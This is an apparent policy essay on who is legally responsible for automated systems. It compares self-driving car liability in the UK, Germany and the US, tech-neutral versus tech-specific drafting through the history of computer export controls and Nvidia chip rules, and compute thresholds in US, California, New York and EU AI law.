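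The legislation distinguishes between the periods before and after a handover. The car may issue a "transition demand", a request for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. Regulations must be designed to ensure that disabled users can perceive the request, that the period is long enough for a person to prepare and take over, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. The car must sound or show another alert when the period ends, and respond safely if nobody takes over. The person's immunity ends with the period, even if they have not taken control, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover.

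None of this has reached a court. The authorisation provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, and Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reports that the government aims to put the Act into practice in 2027.

### Why the Law Commissions rejected SAE levels

The Law Commissions borrowed much of SAE's vocabulary but did not tie their test to any of its levels. SAE assigns a level according to what the designer intended, whereas the Commissions wanted a regulator to verify what the car can do. They had also found during consultation that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

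They had particular trouble with the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 system is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, without any help. But SAE accepts a stop in the car's own lane as a minimal risk condition, and some Level 3 systems can stop that way in limited circumstances. After a rare catastrophic failure, a Level 4 car may also simply stop in its lane. A regulator who saw both cars stop on a motorway might not be able to tell which was Level 3 and which was Level 4.

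Level 3 also requires the person to notice certain failures without being prompted, such as a burst tyre. The Commissions thought this was unrealistic, since even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard when a tyre bursts. Like Koopman, they doubted that people stay alert while a machine drives. The technology may improve by small steps, they wrote, but "humans either pay attention or they do not". Their test therefore goes beyond Level 3 by requiring the car to be safe even if the person responds only to a clear request to take over. It can require less than Level 4, because the regulator may allow the maker to rely on the person responding to that request.

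French law expected more of users, requiring them to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles, and Australia's National Transport Commission recommended something similar. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about this approach. They worried that lawmakers would require users to respond to whatever the machine could not handle, whether or not a distracted person could notice it, and that companies could then blame users for the machine's failures.

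The Law Commissions could not say how long a handover should take. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a minimum of ten seconds, but a literature review for the Department for Transport found no single accepted figure, and some consultees doubted that a person could safely take over a moving vehicle without much more time. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the period to regulations. If regulators set it too short, the law will hold people responsible for driving before they are able to drive, which the Act was meant to prevent.

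### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has legislated on automated driving twice. Under a 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, a driver may turn away from the road while the automation drives but must stay alert enough to notice when to take over. The driver has to do so when the car asks, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer be used as intended. Road signs and bad weather came up in parliamentary discussion as possible examples, though a driver absorbed in a film is unlikely to notice a road sign.

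In 2021, a second law dealt with vehicles that have no driver and created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, for instance when the only way past an obstruction would break a traffic rule. The supervisor need not watch the road continuously. If the car cannot continue, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and contact the supervisor.

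Britain's licensed operator is an organisation, whereas Germany's supervisor is a person with specified powers. German law is more exact about what a human must be able to do, but it is also more likely to leave an employee at a screen facing blame for a decision that the company's software and staffing made difficult. It reduces this risk by also putting duties on the vehicle's manufacturer and keeper, and by letting victims claim damages from the keeper without proving fault. The keeper of a fleet will usually be the company that runs it.

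### Three crashes with a human in the seat

American prosecutors and juries have so far dealt mostly with cars that still required someone to watch the road. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee behind the wheel, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors.

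Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez plainly was not doing the job. But Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a machine that seldom needed help, and had decided which safety systems would be on. A criminal court considering only the driver's conduct could not account for Uber's decisions.

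Kevin Aziz Riad's case was simpler for prosecutors because he was an ordinary customer. In December 2019 his Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. The state charged him with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023, and Tesla faced no criminal charge. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, and *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to SAE's terms, gives the usual view of such features: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

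In the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside.

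Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. Its supporters dispute both the finding of liability and the amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes the verdict as an expansion of product liability that would oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation if it did not throw out the whole verdict. That would be about $128 million, counting only Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument is not persuasive by itself, since the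 jury's percentages measure each party's part in the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved.

The jury found that the product was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It did not find that Tesla was driving, and its findings are compatible with McGee being in control the whole time. Product liability can therefore reach a manufacturer that a control test would miss, though only after somebody has been hurt and spent years in court.

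### Control that changes hands in seconds

A law that names the operator "while the system is on" needs to define "on". In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reported that the driver blamed Autopilot and that the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla. The NTSB then found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Both accounts could be partly true, because a driver can take over the speed while the software is still steering.

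The UK Act reduces this problem by requiring each authorisation to specify how a feature turns on and off. If a vehicle has several features, the authorisation must also make it possible to tell which one was on at any moment. Under the Act, a person who has just taken back control is not guilty of an offence that results from something the car did while driving itself, unless their own driving after the handover also fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

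These provisions depend on records that show whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires a car to log every activation, deactivation and request to take over, with the date and time. It does not require the location, which the Law Commissions thought essential. One response to their consultation pointed out that if such a car hit a pedestrian with no witnesses, there might be no clear way to establish what happened. The company responsible for the driving system may also hold the best evidence of whether the system was driving, whereas courts in drunk-driving cases can ask an officer where the key was.

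### A named company that did not cause the fault

Naming one company in advance means the law will sometimes hold it responsible for somebody else's mistake. An authorised car that runs a red light can lose its authorisation even if a supplier's faulty camera was the cause. The argument for accepting this is that the authorised entity can find the fault, update the software and recall the cars, and can write its supply contracts so that the supplier pays. Victims can be compensated without proof of fault, because Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable to people injured by a car that was driving itself.

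Under the Act, a user-in-charge loses the immunity if they deliberately interfere with the equipment so that a feature runs outside its authorised places or conditions.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a modification is made in good faith. Disabled drivers often have hand controls or other adaptations fitted to their cars, and the Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee told the Law Commissions that the authorised entity should remain responsible for the safety of this work, even when another firm does it. That would spare the driver and the small workshop, but it would make the manufacturer responsible for changes it did not make and might not know about. The Commissions recommended more research on disability but did not settle the question. The original developer of a fine-tuned open-weight model is in a similar position, but cannot recall the model as a carmaker can recall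 a car.

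## Technology-specific and technology-neutral drafting

California's rules for self-driving cars depend on the SAE levels, whereas Britain's self-driving test applies regardless of what equipment does the driving. Lawyers call the British approach technology-neutral drafting, which means writing a law in terms of functions or effects without naming a technology. They have argued about it for decades, mostly in copyright, surveillance and telecommunications law. Over much the same period, the American government took a technology-specific approach to computer exports, restricting machines above a set speed. Its record of choosing and changing that speed is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in AI law.

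### The case for neutral wording

Supporters expect a technology-neutral law to treat old and new ways of doing the same thing alike, and to last longer because it covers new inventions without amendment. The US Copyright Act of 1976 is a standard example. As Linford (2016) explains in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, the Act protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", and the congressional report on the Act mentions performances through devices "not yet in use or even invented".

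*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), a comment from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the argument to AI. Killing people is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI, so on this view legislatures should punish bad outcomes and pass no AI laws. The comment also challenges readers to show that Colorado's statutory definition of AI, roughly a machine that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, excludes an ordinary light switch. This is a fair objection to broad definitions, but it doesn't apply to a compute threshold, which would exclude light switches. Punishing bad outcomes also happens only after the harm, and a regulator who wants to see a safety plan beforehand has to specify in advance who must write one.

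Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a longer case for leaving new technology to general law. It argues that people greet each invention, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then legislation, although the existing law of fraud, contract and injury could deal with most of the resulting problems. Statutes aimed at one technology tend to favour the large firms that help to shape them. For example, Bluesky, a small competitor of the big platforms, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required social-media companies to check their users' ages. Such statutes also become outdated because amending rules is so slow and legally risky that American agencies often avoid trying, a problem Dickinson calls ossification.

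### Why wording alone is not enough

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, shares the aims of neutral drafting but doubts that drafters can achieve them with words. Suppose a law requires every new car to have anti-lock brakes. A drafter could allow other kinds of brake by instead requiring cars to stop from a certain speed within a certain distance on a wet road. But if somebody invented a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, the law would forbid it even though it served the law's purpose. A broader ban on harmful collisions would still miss vehicles that fly or pass through solid objects. The broadest law, requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life, would cover every invention but would probably not change the design of any car.

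Inventions can also split the meaning of a word. Before in vitro fertilisation, nobody had a reason to ask which woman was a child's "mother". Afterwards one woman could supply the egg and another give birth, and no drafter in 1800 could have prepared for that by choosing words more carefully. Sometimes the facts that justified a rule change. The American radio law of 1927 gave stations exclusive frequencies because two stations on the same frequency interfered with each other. Engineers later found ways to share frequencies, which removed much of the reason for the rule.

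Bennett Moses recommends writing a statute at the most general level at which people can still apply it, leaving the details to an expert agency that can amend them faster than a legislature can, and having judges read the text in light of its purpose. Professional drafters recognise the problem. The editor of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2014), introducing a paper on it by the drafter Geoff Lawn, remarked that drafters cannot predict the future and that Lawn, understandably, had no easy solutions.

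### Greenberg's objections and the reply

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, goes further and argues that neutral drafting often defeats its own purpose. Congress cannot predict the drawbacks of applying an old law to a new kind of technology, because it foresees only improvements on what it knows. Greenberg calls this the problem of prediction. General wording also widens a law's "penumbra", the range of cases where it is unclear whether the law applies. Companies litigate these cases for years because Congress assumes that a neutral law needs no updating.

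"Perspective" here means the judge's perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, yet courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems worked differently internally. Technological neutrality can also be a "pretense", because extending old rights to every new service protects established businesses from new ones.

Greenberg proposes that Congress name categories of technology, such as devices for recording films or sending them to the public, and also cover anything substantively equivalent. An agency would decide which new inventions qualify. If an invention fit no category, its maker would usually pay a fee set by the agency, and copyright owners could not shut it down. Greenberg calls this scheme "technological discrimination".

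Linford finds Greenberg mostly right about the problems but doubts the proposed solution. A list of narrow categories would have unclear boundaries around each one, giving courts more borderline cases to decide. Disagreement among officials would replace disagreement among judges, and copyright owners would have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had a right at all. Linford also does not accept the charge of pretense, because Congress openly chose to apply the same rights to old and new technology. Linford would keep the fee, since courts could order a useful new service to pay instead of shutting it down, without any new statute.

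In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), law professor Paul Ohm argues that the usual complaint about technology-specific laws, that they become outdated, is a reason to favor them. When a surveillance statute that names a technology becomes outdated, Congress has to decide again how much power the police should have over whatever came next. Under neutral wording, police powers can grow with each new device without a vote.

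Whether Congress revisits a dated law may depend on whom the law hurts. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, point out that under a permissive approach to a new technology, the people it harms have to campaign for a rule, while under a precautionary approach, the companies that profit from it have to campaign against one. The size, wealth and organisation of each group affect whether anyone corrects an early mistake. A few large companies can usually get a hearing more easily than millions of people who may not know they have been harmed.

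### Six months in an inbox

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a good test of Ohm's argument. Under it, investigators needed a warrant to obtain a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they could use a subpoena or a court order requiring less evidence than a warrant, as long as they notified the customer, and they could often delay the notice. This was reasonable in 1986 because storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail, so a message left on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. Within twenty years, free webmail services were encouraging people to keep everything.

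The rule specifies a number of days and no technology. It became outdated because its drafters relied on the price of storage at the time, much as the 1927 radio law's drafters relied on the interference they knew.

Congress was slow to revisit the law. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, however old. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress there was no principled basis for treating older messages differently. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to abolish the distinction, but the bill died in the Senate.

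The dated rule did attract attention, but it took 24 years for a court to remove most of its effect. The court did so by applying the Fourth Amendment, which has protected "papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches since 1791 and is about as technology-neutral as any legal text. In the meantime, the harm fell on people whose old email the police had read, some of whom would not have known for months. This fits Crootof and Ard's account better than Ohm's.

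### An antenna for every viewer

In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court held that cable companies did not "perform" television programmes under the Copyright Act when they picked up broadcasts with an antenna and sent them to subscribers by wire, so they owed the copyright owners nothing. Congress reversed this in 1976. Under the new Act, a company performs a work publicly if it transmits it to the public "by means of any device or process", even if viewers receive it in different places at different times. Congress also let cable systems rebroadcast for a set fee, under a provision that Linford describes as open only to technologies that fit its narrow definitions.

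Aereo, a start-up that opened in New York in 2012, designed its equipment around the statute. It kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse and assigned one to each viewer while they watched. It made a separate recording for each viewer and streamed it to that viewer alone. An appeals court had approved a remote video recorder in 2008 because each copy went to a single customer, and Aereo argued that it too made only private transmissions. One appeals judge called the system "a Rube Goldberg-like contrivance", but the lower courts refused to stop it.

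In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo, mainly because it closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had targeted in 1976. The dissenters objected that resemblance to cable television made a poor rule. The majority declined to say what the decision meant for cloud storage. Aereo then offered to pay the fee that cable companies pay, but the Copyright Office refused to treat it as a cable system. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November.

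The neutral wording worked in one important respect, because judges could apply it 38 years later to a system engineered to avoid it. But Aereo spent two years in the penumbra that Greenberg describes, with lower courts on its side, and could not have known how the case would end. It resembled a cable company closely enough to infringe copyright, but it did not qualify for the licence that cable companies pay for. That harsh result came from combining a technology-neutral right with a technology-specific licence, and Linford's suggestion that courts order payment would have softened it.

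### A speed limit for computers

Export control is a harder case because an exporter has to know before shipping a machine whether it needs a licence. From the early 1990s the United States, wary of helping other countries design weapons, required licences for computers above a certain "composite theoretical performance", which engineers calculated from the machine's specifications in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS measures speed, while the training-compute totals in AI law count operations, but both are proxies for capability. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, noted in 1998 that a higher MTOPS figure meant more raw power in principle, but not necessarily better performance on any given application.

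The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS, and by 1996 it was 1,500. In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. For a group of fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for possible military buyers. The administration expected machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years.

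Congress then wrote a numerical threshold into a defence act, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. U.S. Code's *Export Approvals for High Performance Computers* quotes the act, which required a licence to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the listed countries if any one of several senior officials objected. Exporters had to give notice, and the officials had ten days to respond. Samuel Berger, the president's national security adviser, had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". Against this, Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* cites the government's own testimony that companies were exporting about two such computers a week.

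Berger would soon have been right. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so one ordinary chip exceeded the figure Congress had chosen less than three years earlier. But Congress had allowed the president to change the level after sending it a written justification, and presidents did so repeatedly. For countries such as China and Russia, the level above which a civilian buyer's computer needed a licence rose as follows.

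| Date | Level in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now the same for military buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold rise in six years. Counting from 1993, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase.

Officials chose each new level mainly by forecasting which computers would soon be on the market. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so they set the level at 28,000. This method makes sense if the aim is to avoid restricting computers that are too widely available to control, but it has little to do with danger. A weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 needed no more in 2002, and by then exporters could ship a computer able to run it to China without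 a licence.

### What the auditors found

In December 2000, GAO published its harshest review, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The rules applied to individual machines, but engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster. Some had already used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new licensing threshold. The report included photographs of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India.

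The measure also depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors, so real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. An advisory committee had looked at three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem.

GAO also faulted the president's justifications. The law required them to cover all potential military uses of computers at the new level. A study for the government had identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the August 2000 report covered 22.

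The administration had justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO asked all ten that year and found that only Unisys was making one. The forecast had come from industry, and a letter from a coalition of computer exporters had prompted the review. Dickinson's warning about firms shaping the rules that bind them applies here.

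GAO's reports are not fully consistent. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters, but in 2002 it objected to raising the threshold because countries of concern had had difficulty building comparable machines. Los Alamos scientists had told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to operate, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. The State Department, however, thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. Clustering clearly weakened the controls, but it is hard to tell how much they still achieved.

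Regulating computer exports by end user proved no easier than regulating them by speed. Until August 2000, the licensing threshold depended partly on whether the buyer was military or civilian, a distinction similar to a test of who controls the system. But GAO reported in 2002 that the United States could not monitor the end use of many of the computers it exported to places such as China. An exporter can calculate a computer's speed in MTOPS before shipping it, but finding out who is using it abroad a year later requires inspectors and a government willing to admit them.

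### The replacement measure of 2006

The government dropped MTOPS after an expert panel in 2004. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, explains why. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap personal-computer chips by then performed in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated the chips' scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. The government considered vector computers more important for national security.

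The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and expresses the result in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The licensing threshold was 0.75, so a vector machine crossed it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The bureau based the 0.3 factor on a rough comparison of how the two types performed on a range of applications.

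The change exposed some numbers that officials had forgotten to update, which is a risk when several rules repeat the same number. One control still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. Another provision still used a figure of 500 because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it when raising the main threshold.

The new measure was better, but the reason for the new threshold was no clearer. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had not adequately documented how they arrived at the threshold of 0.75, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, all but one of them could go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. The Defense Department answered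 that nobody could practically assess every military use of a technology that changed so fast, although the law required that assessment.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended export controls to AI by restricting sales of advanced chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The new control-list entry covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its data links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). It also had to score at least 4,800 on a scale the bureau later named total processing performance. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore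 scores 4,800.

This reversed the bureau's 2006 decision to stop counting short numbers, which it had made because they inflated the scores of cheap chips. By 2022, developers trained AI largely using short numbers, so a measure that excluded them would have left out most of the computation used in training.

Because the rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the processing speed and slowed the links between chips. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and in 2023 it added the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes both chips as basically identical to the unrestricted versions, apart from the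 slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. The chips were still good enough for serious work, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The bureau rewrote the measure in October 2023 and dropped the test of link speed, so a score of 4,800 alone was now enough for control. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A smaller chip fell under the strictest controls if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily lists a second band for chips with a density below 5.92. It covers scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The bureau said it wanted to reach chips that fell below the 2022 thresholds but were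 still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

The density limit was meant to stop customers from joining together many small chips that each fell below the threshold for total performance. The revised rule, issued about a year after the first, covered the A800 and H800.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored just under 2,400, with a density of about 2.9, so neither set of limits covered it. Its memory was also faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps a chip run finished models quickly, but the rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well.

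*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building safeguards into AI chips, argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible, and that these chip rules are a useful real-world proof of concept. That seems fair if "feasible" means that companies can apply the rule, since Nvidia had no trouble working out which chips it could sell.

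### What the record supports for each side

Nvidia's chips and Aereo's antennas were both designed to fit the wording of a law. A court applying general words stopped Aereo without any action from Congress, whereas officials applying a numerical threshold had to allow the A800 until they wrote a new one. This is the strongest evidence for neutral drafting. The drawback was that Aereo and its investors lost a business that lower courts had allowed, while Nvidia always knew what the rule permitted.

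Technology-neutral wording would probably have failed in export control. The obvious neutral rule would require a licence for any computer useful in designing nuclear weapons. Physicists designed the first hydrogen bombs on machines far slower than an Intel 386, so the rule would cover nearly every computer ever sold. The licensing office would have to decide which ones to control, and would soon need a numerical threshold.

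The record only partly supports Ohm's argument. Both rules had become outdated, but officials revised the computer threshold seven times in about eight years, while Congress failed to remove the 180-day rule in thirty. Computer makers were losing sales and wanted the threshold raised, whereas nobody made money by protecting old email. The president could also change the threshold alone after reporting to Congress, and American export rules are largely exempt from the advance public comment that slows other agencies. The ossification Dickinson describes is therefore not inevitable, but an AI regulator without that exemption is unlikely to revise its rules as quickly.

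Whether anyone asks for a revision also depends on the direction of the error. When a threshold covers too much, the companies it burdens will complain, and the history of MTOPS suggests that they will get results. When it covers too little, the companies that benefit have an incentive to keep quiet, so correction depends on officials who are watching the market and have the power to act. The Commerce Department had such officials in 2023, and the correction still took a year. In 1997 Congress required a written justification for each threshold increase to guard against careless ones, but auditors found the justifications inadequate in 2000, 2002 and 2006.

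## How compute thresholds are written and counted

Most drafters of frontier AI laws have chosen a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Applying either one requires deciding which operations count and, when one company builds on another's model, whose operations count.

### Why legislators chose compute

The training compute of a typical language model is roughly six times its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the EU AI Act, give figures of 1.3 × 10^23 operations for a model with 600 million parameters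 and 7.5 × 10^22 for one with 3.8 billion. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

A developer chooses both quantities before training, so it can estimate the total in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out that a high threshold spares universities, individual researchers and small firms. The law does not have to define any of these groups.

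Outsiders can verify the total from a cloud company's rental records, and California's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) relied on this. The bill would have required anyone running a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to assess whether a customer meant to train a model it covered. At full speed, such a cluster reaches 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade. Nvidia could slow the links between its chips and still sell a useful product, but a developer who cuts compute generally gets a less capable, and so less risky, model. They regard better algorithms, which get more out of each operation, as gradual progress rather than evasion. A regulator might not care about that distinction if the resulting model is dangerous.

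They recommend compute only as a first filter, so their case does not require it to be a good measure of risk. They want a threshold to show regulators who is building models that could cause large-scale harm, and to make those developers spend money on finding out how dangerous the models are. A regulator could also require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They think risk estimates and capability tests are better guides but come too late to serve as the first filter.

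According to the law journal article, a model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and the ability seemed to appear at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way testers score the answers. If the jumps are real, no single threshold can mark where a given danger begins.

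### The thresholds side by side

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold. Companies developing a model above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but CSIS notes that most state bills still use the order's threshold as their reference point and that EU negotiators also used it as a benchmark.

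| Text | Status | Compute threshold | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning cost above $10 million |
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | More than 10^25 creates a presumption | None; the Commission can also designate models below the threshold |
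| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 10^26, including later modifications | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Passed June 2025, later amended | More than 10^26, with a separate tier for distilled models | Training cost of at least $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Enacted | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |

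New York's amendments brought its law into line with California's. KPMG (2026) describes the law Illinois enacted in mid-2026 as based on those two. A federal law could displace all three. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation for a light national framework that would override state AI laws. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the act's purposes.

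SB 1047 was the only one of these texts to set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning. It also priced compute at the average market rate for cloud services when training started, so a developer would have known beforehand whether a run would cost more than $100 million. As chips get cheaper, smaller firms can afford 10^26 operations, but the cost condition would have exempted them from the bill's requirements.

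Both California texts count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Developers now train almost entirely with floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler point out that this could change. On a literal reading of the Act, a developer could then fall below the EU threshold by switching to integer arithmetic, without training a smaller model.

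### The EU presumption and how to rebut it

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 operations, but the provider can contest this presumption.

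A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the compute for as long as the model exists, in case the total crosses the threshold later.

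When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof and can submit test results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, including how far its compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A promise of safeguards does not help the provider's case, because the Commission believes a dangerous model still needs regulating even if its safeguards are good.

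A provider that contests its model's classification bears the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and if it succeeds, it is free of them only from the day it learns of the decision. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which its *General FAQ* explains as a way to cover models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute condition. The Act can therefore correct over-inclusion through rebuttal and under-inclusion through designation, but both require officials to judge what a model can do, which the compute threshold was supposed to postpone.

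The Commission uses a second, much lower figure to decide whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. It considered listing the tasks such a model must be able to perform but concluded that this was not feasible. Under its guidelines, a model generally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech does not qualify, but a model below the figure can still qualify if it does a wide range of things well.

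### Which arithmetic counts

According to the law journal article, developers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. The AI Act and SB 53 count more than that. Under the Commission's guidelines, which give the most detailed rules so far, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

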